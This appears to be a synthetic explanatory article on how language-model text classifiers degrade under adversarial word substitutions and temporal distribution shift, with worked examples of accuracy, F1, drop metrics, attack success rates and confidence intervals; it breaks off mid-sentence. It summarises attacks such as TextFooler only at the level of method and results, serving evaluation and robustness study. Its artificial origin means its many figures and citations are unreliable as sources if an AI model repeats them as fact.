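# How large language models lose accuracy in text classification when inputs are adversarial or come from a later period, and how to measure the loss

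## What changes when a language model classifies text it was not prepared for?

Text classification assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use it to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use it to find hate speech, and companies use it to learn whether customers liked a product. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text using very large collections of it, can do all of these tasks. Developers usually judge them by a test score, such as the share of texts the model labels correctly. This score measures performance only on the test texts, and it can fall when someone rewrites a text to mislead the model or when the texts come from a later period than the model's training data.

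A shop might sort product reviews into positive, neutral and negative. "The battery lasts two days and I love it" is positive, "Does the job" is neutral, and "Stopped working after a week" is negative. The correct label comes from the customer's star rating, with four or five stars counting as positive, three as neutral, and one or two as negative.

### Fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting

The shop can use a language model in two ways. It can take a pretrained model, which has already learned from general text, and train it further on correctly labelled reviews. This training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, and the result is a fine-tuned classifier. The shop can instead use zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled reviews. It writes an instruction ("Label this review positive, neutral or negative"), adds the review, and takes the model's answer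 as the label.

Labelled examples show how often each class occurs and where the annotators drew the line between classes, which a short instruction usually leaves out. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, give a sense of how much the second omission matters. They replaced the methods of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user lists, with no training on the task. Working from an instruction alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 English test sets. Where the published method had been trained on the paper's own labelled data, Jev did so on only 4 of 38.

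On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, the main cause was judged to be an annotation convention that is not evident from the label's name. For example, annotators of one hate speech dataset used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups. They gave the label to 150 test posts, while Jev, which applied the words literally, gave it to 85. The diagnosis is somewhat tentative because a language model drafted the list of causes, which one author then checked, and adding sentences that spell out the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average.

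A larger model does not necessarily make up for a lack of labelled examples. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) examines a political science task in which small fine-tuned models outscored general models 100 to 6,000 times their size. But the advantage of fine-tuning depends on the task and on how many labelled examples are available. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that DeBERTa, a comparatively small model, needed 100 to 250 labelled examples to overtake Jev on hate speech. On a dataset of user requests sorted by intent, DeBERTa did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

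### What an ordinary test assumes

To test a fine-tuned classifier, a developer normally collects labelled reviews, sets some aside at random, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the reviews set aside. The random split ensures that training and test reviews come from the same source. Each pair of a text x and a label y is an independent draw from one joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of text and label. The test score estimates how well the model will do on further draws from P.

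Deployment breaks this assumption because reviews keep arriving after the developer has stopped collecting them, and the later reviews can differ. The shop may add a product line, a supplier may ship a faulty batch, or customers may pick up new expressions. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) observe in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that anyone who tracks opinion over time already rejects the assumption, since there would be nothing to track if the shares of positive and negative texts could not change.

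The original distribution is harder to identify when a model is used zero-shot. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that it is difficult to establish how a test relates to the training data because pretraining collections are very large and often not public. The shop may not know whether its test reviews were already in the collection, but it can compare those reviews with the ones arriving now.

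### Three ways the distribution can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each text is, and P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given text. P(y) is the proportion of texts in each class, and P(x | y) is how common each text is within a given class. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors change.

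Covariate shift occurs when P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, meaning that the classifier receives different texts but the rule for labelling them is unchanged. For example, a shop that trained its classifier on book reviews might start selling electronics and receive reviews about batteries and screens. "Died after a week" was always a negative review, but the classifier saw few texts like it in training. The shift lowers accuracy because a classifier only approximates P(y | x), and the approximation is likely to be poor where training texts were scarce. Covariate shift can also happen over time. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, note that tweets from 2018 are longer than earlier ones and mention more people, places and organisations.

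Class proportions can also change while the texts within each class look as they did before. This is label shift, also known as prior probability shift. After a faulty batch, the shop's negative reviews read like earlier negative reviews, but there are more of them. The Amazon reviews that González and colleagues used show how far proportions can differ between departments:

| | Positive (4–5 stars) | Neutral (3 stars) | Negative (1–2 stars) |
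|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 74.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |
| Electronics | 63.5% | 9.3% | 27.2% |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of positive reviews, 50% of neutral ones and 80% of negative ones, for both books and electronics. It will correctly label 88.3% of the book reviews but 86.7% of the electronics reviews, because the two sets contain different proportions of each class.

Label shift also changes the best answer for ambiguous texts. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P(y), so if a lukewarm review is equally typical of the neutral and negative classes, the better guess is whichever class is more common at the time. A fine-tuned classifier has learned the class proportions of its labelled data, and since the developer knows them, standard methods can correct for a change. A zero-shot model has no such proportions, so Iqbal and colleagues substitute its average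 prediction on a sample of unlabelled texts. They give the example of a bank that sends a message to a human whenever its model is less than 90% confident. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint, but after an outage four in ten are. In their simulations of such changes, the reliability of the zero-shot model Jev's confidence fell significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one of five datasets. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, the difference was at most one percentage point on every dataset, so the lack of known proportions does not seem to have made Jev especially sensitive to label shift.

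The remaining possibility is concept shift, in which P(y | x) itself changes, so the same text should now get a different label. If the shop decides to count three-star reviews as negative, the correct label for "Does the job" changes from neutral to negative. Changes in usage can have the same effect. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift, gives the example of "queer". The word has often been used as a slur, but some of the people it targeted have reclaimed it, so whether a sentence containing it is abusive can depend on who wrote it. González and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest kind for any learned model. The old data does not contain the new rule, so the model needs new labels or a new instruction to follow it.

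These definitions describe pure cases, but real data usually mix them. Moving from books to electronics changes both the vocabulary and the class proportions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider it insufficient for common tasks to assume only covariate shift or only label shift, and analyses a form of shift that combines the two. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues collected tweets by US politicians to predict each author's party. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. The topics politicians argued about presumably changed too. A lower score on later text therefore does not show, by itself, whether the content, the class proportions or both changed.

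### A worst case and an average

An adversarial input is text that someone has altered to make a classifier err without changing its correct label. Temporal shift is distribution shift that occurs when text comes from a different period. Both can lower a classifier's score, but tests for them measure different quantities.

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to text x, and let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let A(x) be the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself: for example, every version with at most two misspelled words. E stands for the average over draws from a distribution. The two objectives are:

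Adversarial loss = E over (x, y) from P_old of [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Temporal loss = E over (x, y) from P_new of [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The adversarial error rate is the share of original reviews that the classifier gets wrong in at least one permitted altered version. If it labels "Stoped working after a week" positive, that review counts as a failure, no matter how many other misspellings it handles correctly. For new reviews, the measure is the ordinary error rate.

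| | Adversarial test | Temporal test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | An opponent looking for errors | Writers and events over time |
| Test texts | Altered copies of the original texts | New texts |
| Correct label | Carried over from the original | Assigned to each new text |
| Comparison | Each altered text with its own original | One set of texts with another |

Some researchers treat both as instances of one problem. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, define robustness as performance on test data from any distribution other than the training one, whether someone constructed it by altering texts or it occurred naturally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, explain that adversarial testing began as a study of small worst-case changes, separate from work on distribution shift,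 and argue that altered texts can count as draws from a distribution close to the original. The 2021 thesis supplies a formula that covers both, the worst expected loss over a family Q of distributions:

max over q in Q of [ E over (x, y) from q of ℓ(f(x), y) ]

For an adversarial test, Q contains every distribution that an opponent could produce by altering the old texts within the limits. For a temporal test, Q contains only the later period's distribution, so taking the maximum has no effect.

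Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, distinguish adversarial changes from natural shifts in their notation. An adversarial change turns (X, Y) into (X + δ, Y), where δ is the alteration and the label Y stays the same, whereas a natural shift means only that the training and test distributions differ. Because the label stays the same, each altered text can be paired with its original, which makes an adversarial result easier to interpret. Both versions describe the same product and express the same opinion, so a new error points to the alteration. This reasoning depends on the alteration really preserving the label, and Wang and colleagues cite work in which a significant portion of altered texts had lost their original label or left human raters in disagreement. A temporal test avoids that problem because each new review has its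 own label, but next year's reviews may be easier or harder to classify than this year's.

The adversarial loss can never be lower than the loss on unaltered texts, because A(x) includes the original text. In practice an attack tries only some of the permitted versions, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true worst case. Moving to a later period, however, can raise or lower the loss. Agarwal and Nenkova fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model, on Amazon reviews from 2001–2003. Its F1 score for negative reviews, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 69.9 on reviews from 2004–2006 to 73.9 on reviews from 2016–2018.

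Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which a model's output remains "stable or correct" under either kind of change. Stability and correctness are different properties, since a classifier that labels every review positive is perfectly stable but mislabels every negative review. Both objectives above measure correctness.

In some applications, text changes over time partly because people try to evade the classifier. Spammers, for example, change their wording to get past filters, so a test on later spam measures the combined effect of ordinary language change and deliberate evasion. Agarwal and Nenkova consider such cases the exception, and think most language change, including change in how reviewers express sentiment, is not an attempt at evasion.

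### Updates to the model

A score can also change over time because the vendor has replaced the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 questions about whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The questions were identical, so temporal shift did not cause these changes. The June version of GPT-4 scored close to 50% because it called almost every number composite and half of the numbers were composite, not because it guessed at random.

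Vendors do not always rename a model when they make such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The study found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Smaller changes occur from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that, for every chatbot in the experiment, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Possible reasons include model updates, changes in how the service routes requests, and web searches that give the chatbot new material.

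Write S(v, t) for the score of model version v on texts from period t. A shop that measures its classifier in January and again in December observes the left-hand side of this equation:

S(v₂, t₂) − S(v₁, t₁) = [ S(v₁, t₂) − S(v₁, t₁) ] + [ S(v₂, t₂) − S(v₁, t₂) ]

The first bracket is the effect of the new texts on the old model, and the second is the effect of the update on the new texts. To separate them, the shop has to run the January version on the December reviews, so that version must be fixed and still available from the vendor. Šuppa and Kopčan, for example, sent every request to a single dated snapshot of Jev.

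### The two dates of a fine-tuned model

A model can be out of date in two respects, because its pretraining data end at the training cutoff while the labelled data used for fine-tuning may come from a different date. For example, a shop might fine-tune a 2026 model on reviews from 2019. The model would have learned recent vocabulary, but its class proportions and its line between neutral and negative would be those of 2019. Luu and colleagues use "language shift" for change that makes the pretrained model stale, and "task shift" for change in the relationship between texts and labels, which makes the labelled data stale. They do not try to separate the two, which they consider difficult.

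Published experiments often vary only one of these dates. Agarwal and Nenkova estimate that RoBERTa's pretraining text runs to about 2019, so the version they fine-tuned on reviews from 2001–2003 had already learned from text written throughout the test period. Its result on the 2016–2018 reviews shows how a model performs when its labels are old but its pretraining text is recent.

The available evidence suggests that the date of the labels matters more than the date of the pretraining text. Luu and colleagues found that further pretraining on text from the target period brought small gains compared with fine-tuning on labelled data from that period. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found that models lost performance on social media tasks under temporal shift whether or not their pretraining text included the test period. It is less clear how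 far this applies to current models, because Luu and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, which is much older and smaller.

A zero-shot classifier has no labelled data that can become outdated, so how outdated it is depends only on its training cutoff. If the vendor does not disclose the cutoff, a tester has to estimate it.

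## How are accuracy, F1 and the drop between two tests calculated?

Every score for a classifier summarises a table that counts the labels the classifier gave to the texts of each class. The table below shows the results of an invented test in which the shop's classifier sorts 100 reviews. Each row is a true class, and each column is a label the classifier gave.

| True class | Label: positive | Label: neutral | Label: negative | Total |
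|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 4 | 3 | 70 |
| Neutral | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Negative | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 10 | 22 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that receive the correct label. Here it is (63 + 4 + 16) / 100, or 83%. Readers can't tell from this figure that the classifier gets six of the ten neutral reviews wrong, so researchers also calculate scores for each class.

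The recall of a class is the share of its texts that the classifier finds. It finds 16 of the 20 negative reviews, a recall of 0.80. Precision is the share of texts with a given label that really belong to the class. Of the 22 reviews with the label "negative", 16 are negative, a precision of 0.73. Low recall means that the shop misses complaints, and low precision means that its staff spend time on customers who had none. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to a ratio of counts:

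F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (texts with the label + texts in the class)

For negative reviews, F1 is 2 × 16 / (22 + 20), or 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If the classifier labelled every review negative, its recall for that class would be 1.00 and its precision 0.20, but its F1 would be only 0.33.

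### Averaging over the classes

A test with three classes produces three F1 scores, which can be combined into one in several ways. Macro averaging takes the unweighted mean of the class scores. Weighted averaging weights each class's score by its share of the test texts. Micro averaging pools the counts from all classes and calculates a single score from them.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
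| Positive (70 reviews) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neutral (10 reviews) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Negative (20 reviews) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Macro average | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Micro average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy when each text has one true class and receives one of the listed labels. This is because every mistake is both a false alarm for the predicted class and a miss for the true class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) gives the proof.

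Weighted recall also equals accuracy, whatever the data. If class i has nᵢ of the N texts and the classifier labels cᵢ of them correctly, then:

weighted recall = Σ (nᵢ / N) × (cᵢ / nᵢ) = Σ cᵢ / N = accuracy

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, states the same equality. Readers can use it to check published tables. If a table lists an accuracy of 83% and a weighted recall of 79% for the same test, at least one number is wrong, the two come from different sets of texts, or the second is a macro average. The equality also means that accuracy must lie between the lowest and the highest class recall. Weighted precision and weighted F1 need not equal accuracy, and they match it in the table above only by coincidence.

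Two different formulas are called macro F1. The more common one averages the classes' F1 scores, as in the table. The other takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. Opitz cites a proof that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and quotes a competition team that developed its system with one formula before learning that the organisers used the other. Only 10 of 42 papers describing recent classification competitions (23.8%) gave a formula for their metric.

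The choice of average can also change which model wins. Opitz re-scored a 2017 competition that ranked systems by macro recall on sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative. One of the two joint winners had class recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recalls were more even, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. It would arguably be the safer choice for someone who does not know which class will be common next year.

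### The same classifier with fewer positives

Some of these scores can change with the class proportions even when the classifier is as good as before. Suppose a spam filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary messages. We test it on two sets of 1,000 messages, the first with 50% spam and the second with 10%.

| | 50% spam | 10% spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 450 | 90 |
| Spam missed | 50 | 10 |
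| Ordinary messages flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Ordinary messages passed | 450 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision for spam | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Recall for spam | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 for spam | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Macro recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Because spam is now rare, the 10% error rate on ordinary messages produces as many false alarms as correct detections, so precision for spam falls to 0.50 and its F1 falls too. Macro F1 drops by 11 points. Weighted F1 rises slightly, because ordinary messages now carry most of the weight and their F1 has risen to 0.94. If the two columns were tests from 2024 and 2026, a reader who saw only macro F1 would probably conclude, wrongly, that the filter had become less accurate over time.

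Accuracy stays the same here only because the filter has equal recall on both classes. When recall differs between classes, accuracy also changes with the class proportions, as it did in the comparison of book and electronics reviews. Macro recall is the only one of the standard metrics Opitz analyses that never depends on class proportions. It equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common.

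This appears to conflict with *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024), which found in a simulation that macro F1 was robust to class proportions in the two-class case. The results differ because the simulated classifier's guesses adapt to the proportions. It gives the right answer with a fixed probability p and otherwise guesses in proportion to how common each class is, so its macro F1 is p + (1 − p)/2 whatever the proportions are. A deployed model with fixed error rates behaves like the spam filter, so its macro F1 changes with the proportions.

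Reporting recall for each class solves most of the problem. Opitz shows that precision in a new setting can then be estimated without new labels, provided that the recalls carry over and the new class proportions are roughly known:

precision = recall × share of texts in the class / share of texts that receive the label

In the second test, the filter flags 180 of 1,000 messages, so the formula gives 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.50, which matches the table. The formula fails when the texts within a class have also changed, because the old recalls no longer apply.

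### Absolute and relative drop

The absolute drop is the starting score minus the later score, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the starting score. The two can rank a pair of models in opposite orders:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 95% → 85% | 60% → 52% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 10.5% | 13.3% |
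| Error rate before and after | 5% → 15% | 40% → 48% |

Model A loses more points, but model B loses a larger share of its original score. Model A now makes three times as many errors as before, and model B makes 1.2 times as many. A shop that pays for each mistake should look at the absolute drop, which gives the number of extra mistakes per hundred texts. It should also compare the scores themselves, because model A is still far better after its loss than model B was before.

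Researchers often use relative drops when tests differ in difficulty. *PromptRobust* (2023), which measures how models cope with altered instructions, introduced the Performance Drop Rate because absolute drops may not be comparable across datasets and models with different starting scores. But as *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of −700%. If a researcher calculates the rate for each text and then averages, a few improvements can outweigh many losses. The rate is also undefined for any text whose starting score is 0. Adding up the scores before dividing, as the formula in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) does, avoids most of these problems.

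The sign convention varies too. LongEval, a competition in which teams classify tweets from later periods than their training data, uses a Relative Performance Drop. Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, an entry to the competition, prints the formula:

relative performance drop = (later score − starting score) / starting score

A loss is therefore negative here, whereas it is positive under the Performance Drop Rate. The starting score comes from a "within time" test set of tweets from the same period as the training data. *LongEval* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' description of the task, ranks the entries by macro F1 on the later tweets and also reports the drop.

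Ninalga's results show why that order of priority makes sense. The table gives macro F1 for three of the five training methods, with the "short" test set coming from within a year of the training data:

| Method | Within time | Short | Reported drop | Recalculated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7266 | 0.6725 | −0.0744 | −0.0745 |
| Self-labelling, then fine-tuning | 0.7355 | 0.6728 | −0.0852 | −0.0852 |
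| The same, with altered dates | 0.7210 | 0.6833 | −0.0532 | −0.0523 |

The method in the middle row has the worst relative drop, but it still scores marginally better than the baseline on the later tweets. Its drop is larger only because it scored higher on the old data, so choosing a model by its drop alone would penalise it for that higher score. Recalculating the drops also reveals a discrepancy in the last row that is too large to come from rounding. Two digits were probably swapped, which doesn't change the ranking.

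Papers use several names for the same subtraction. Kumar and Mishra list accuracy drop, F1 drop and the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance as separate robustness metrics, but these metrics differ only in which score is used and which two tests are compared. The drop can also be calculated from an average of yearly macro F1 scores, which generally gives a different result from using macro F1 over the pooled texts.

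### Scores for altered texts

Adversarial tests allow more detailed measures because each altered text has an original. An attack program usually starts by checking whether the classifier labels the original correctly. If it does not, the program skips the text. If it does, the program searches for an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, and the attempt either succeeds or fails. *SemRoDe* (2024) defines the main measures in terms of these three counts:

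clean accuracy = (successes + failures) / all texts

robust accuracy = failures / all texts

attack success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

Robust accuracy is also called "accuracy under attack" and, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), "after-attack accuracy". The attack success rate leaves out the skipped texts. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that counting them would mix the classifier's ordinary mistakes into a measure of the attack.

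The three measures are linked. One minus the attack success rate is failures / (successes + failures), and multiplying this by clean accuracy cancels the sum in the middle:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The attack success rate is therefore the same as the relative drop in accuracy. Readers can calculate any one of the accuracy before the attack, the accuracy under attack and the attack success rate from the other two. If a paper reports all three, readers can check that they are consistent.

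In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT, an early pretrained model with 110 million parameters. They used 100 short texts from SST-2, a collection of film review excerpts with positive or negative labels. Their attack program, TextFooler, replaces the words that most affect the classifier's output with words of similar meaning. It succeeded on 45 texts, failed on 3 and skipped 52. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and the reported success rate is 93.75%. These figures satisfy the identity, since 0.48 × (1 − 0.9375) = 0.03.

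Gidatkar and colleagues calculated their published success rate by dividing by the 48 texts that BERT labelled correctly, as their algorithm and a later definition in the paper specify. Their first definition instead divides by all the texts in the dataset, which would give 45 / 100, or 45%.

Other papers use the all-texts version on purpose. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) defines attack success rate that way and notes that it then equals the difference in accuracy before and after. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports an "adversarial accuracy" of 100 minus the attack success rate, which is higher than robust accuracy whenever the classifier makes some mistakes on clean text. The BERT experiment could thus appear in print in four ways:

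| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, correct texts only | 45 / 48 | 93.75% |
| Attack success rate, all texts | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Robust accuracy | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| 100 minus attack success rate | 3 / 48 | 6.25% |

Even a carefully defined attack success rate counts every altered text that fools the classifier, including garbled ones. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) proposes counting only those that are well-formed and also get past an attack detector. Under that rule, the success rate of one attack on the model GPT2-XL falls from 94.9% to 6%. A detector that flagged everything would bring the rate to zero, so the paper also reports the share of genuine texts that the detector wrongly flags.

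### When alterations also repair answers

The identity assumes that texts the classifier got wrong at the start stay wrong. This is true of a search that skips them, but many tests apply one fixed alteration, such as a typing error, to every text. Some wrong answers then become right by accident, and the formula needs a second term:

accuracy after = clean accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers broken) + (1 − clean accuracy) × share of wrong answers repaired

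Edits to the inputs can make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and these changes can cancel out in the accuracy score. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits that preserve meaning, reports that swapping in easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, although around fifty answers changed on each.

The label-flip rate measures this instability as the share of texts whose predicted label changes after alteration, whether or not the original label was correct. A flip lowers accuracy if it replaces a correct label with a wrong one, raises accuracy if it does the reverse, and has no effect if it replaces one wrong label with another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers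 under the same kind of altered prompt, but Qwen lost 6.0 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8.0. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong labels. Qwen could also have lost less accuracy because it corrected more wrong answers, and the flip rate and accuracy loss alone are not enough to determine which happened.

A low flip rate is good only if the classifier is also accurate. *Hatevolution* (2025), which studies hate speech detection as language changes, found that all but one of the models with a flip rate of zero gave every text the same label.

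### What a starting accuracy of 48% means

SST-2 has two classes, so random guessing would label about half of the texts correctly. BERT's 48% accuracy in the experiment by Gidatkar and colleagues is no better, probably because the model wasn't fine-tuned. BERT needs fine-tuning to predict sentiment labels, but the paper describes its models as pretrained and doesn't mention fine-tuning.

TextFooler changed about 22% of the words in texts that averaged nine words, or roughly two words per text, and queried the model an average of 48 times per text. If a classifier's labels have little to do with sentiment, an attacker who can try dozens of variants will usually find one that receives the other label. The 93.75% is therefore evidence that this model's output was easy to flip, but it tells us very little about how far an attack degrades a BERT classifier that works.

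The paper's evidence that some models are more robust than BERT is weaker still. Gidatkar and colleagues describe RoBERTa as having "remarkable robustness" because another attack, BERTAttack, never succeeded against it. But RoBERTa labelled only 7 of 20 texts correctly, so the attack had only seven attempts, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. They also report testing RoBERTa on question answering, a different task from BERT's. The summary table gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 20%, while the detailed table gives 35%, which matches the count of 7 out of 20.

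Correcting for chance makes such cases visible. Cohen's kappa, one of the standard corrections, rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is the accuracy we would expect if the classifier assigned its labels at random, in the same proportions as it actually did. With two equally common classes it is 0.5, so BERT's 48% accuracy becomes −0.04 after the correction. The correction also makes the earlier comparison of drops more informative. If models A and B both faced two equally common classes, A's corrected score fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and B's from 0.20 to 0.04. Model B had the smaller absolute drop, but it lost four fifths of its advantage over guessing, while model A lost less than a quarter.

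The guessing baseline depends on the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing with two classes, slightly better with three, and far better with fifty. Kappa is harder to compare between periods because its correction for chance depends on the class proportions. It falls from 0.80 to 0.59 between the two tests even though the spam filter is unchanged. Opitz also shows that an additional error can occasionally raise kappa. Macro recall avoids both problems, and any form of random guessing scores 1 divided by the number of classes.

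### Answers that match no label

A fine-tuned classifier always returns one of its classes, but a zero-shot model writes text that may not be a label. When asked to choose between positive, neutral and negative, it may answer "mixed" or decline to answer. The tester has to decide how to count these replies, and that decision can completely hide a loss.

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly in January, with 2 unusable answers, and 72 of 100 in December, with 12 unusable answers. If unusable answers count as errors, accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. If they are left out, accuracy rises slightly, from 81.6% (80/98) to 81.8% (72/88). Counting them as errors is usually the right choice, because those reviews remain unsorted. Reporting their number separately shows how much of the fall is due to format.

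Unusable answers also affect micro F1 and macro F1. An unusable answer counts as a false negative for the true class but not as a false positive for any other class, so micro precision is higher than micro recall and micro F1 no longer equals accuracy. Weighted recall still equals accuracy. If the software treats "no label" as a fourth class, that class has an F1 of 0, which lowers a macro F1 of 0.80 over three classes to 0.60 over four.

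### How precise is one score?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as random draws from a much larger population and uses the standard formulas:

standard error = √( accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts )

95% interval = accuracy ± 1.96 × standard error

For 37 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 100), or 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is 37% ± 9.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 27.5% to 46.5%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 400 texts.

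*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped distribution of averages only for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a slightly different formula that common software includes, or a Bayesian equivalent.

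The standard formula and the Wilson interval give similar results for scores near the middle of the range, such as 37 out of 100, where the Wilson interval is 28.2% to 46.8%. But robust accuracies are often close to zero, where the standard formula is unreliable. For BERT's 3 out of 100, it gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes negative accuracies, while the Wilson interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. At 0 out of 100, the standard interval has zero width. Attack success rates have wider intervals than the size of the test set suggests, because their denominator excludes the skipped texts. BERT's 93.75% comes from 48 attempts and has a Wilson interval of 83% to 98%.

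Neither formula works for F1, because F1 is not an average of per-text results. Testers often use the bootstrap instead, which means thousands of times drawing texts from the test set at random with replacement and recalculating F1. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, too, are unreliable on small tests, where they prefer Bayesian methods. Macro F1 is especially uncertain when a class is rare. In the invented test at the start of this section, the neutral class accounts for a third of macro F1, but its recall of 0.40 comes from ten reviews and has a Wilson interval of 0.17 to 0.69.

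The ordinary standard error also assumes that test items are independent. Ten altered versions of each of 100 reviews give less information than 1,000 separate reviews, because a review that is hard in one version is probably hard in the others. Tweets about one event have the same problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within such groups, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

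### Is the drop larger than chance?

The right test for a drop depends on whether the two scores are paired, as they are in an adversarial test. Imagine 1,000 reviews on which accuracy goes from 85% to 82% because an alteration breaks 60 correct answers and repairs 30 wrong ones. The other 910 reviews count the same in both tests and add no noise to the difference. The standard error of the drop is

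√( (0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03²) / 1,000 ) = 0.94 points

and the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, uses only the 60 and the 30 and asks how often a fair coin would split 90 tosses so unevenly. Here the probability is about 0.002. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, uses an exact version of the test when fewer than 25 answers change.

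A temporal test has no such pairs, so the uncertainty of both scores enters the difference:

standard error of the drop = √( standard error₁² + standard error₂² )

With 1,000 reviews in each month and the same fall from 85% to 82%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. This interval includes zero, so the fall could be due to sampling chance, although the same fall was clear in the paired test.

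A tester can work out in advance how many texts such a comparison needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For unpaired tests, the number of texts per period is approximately:

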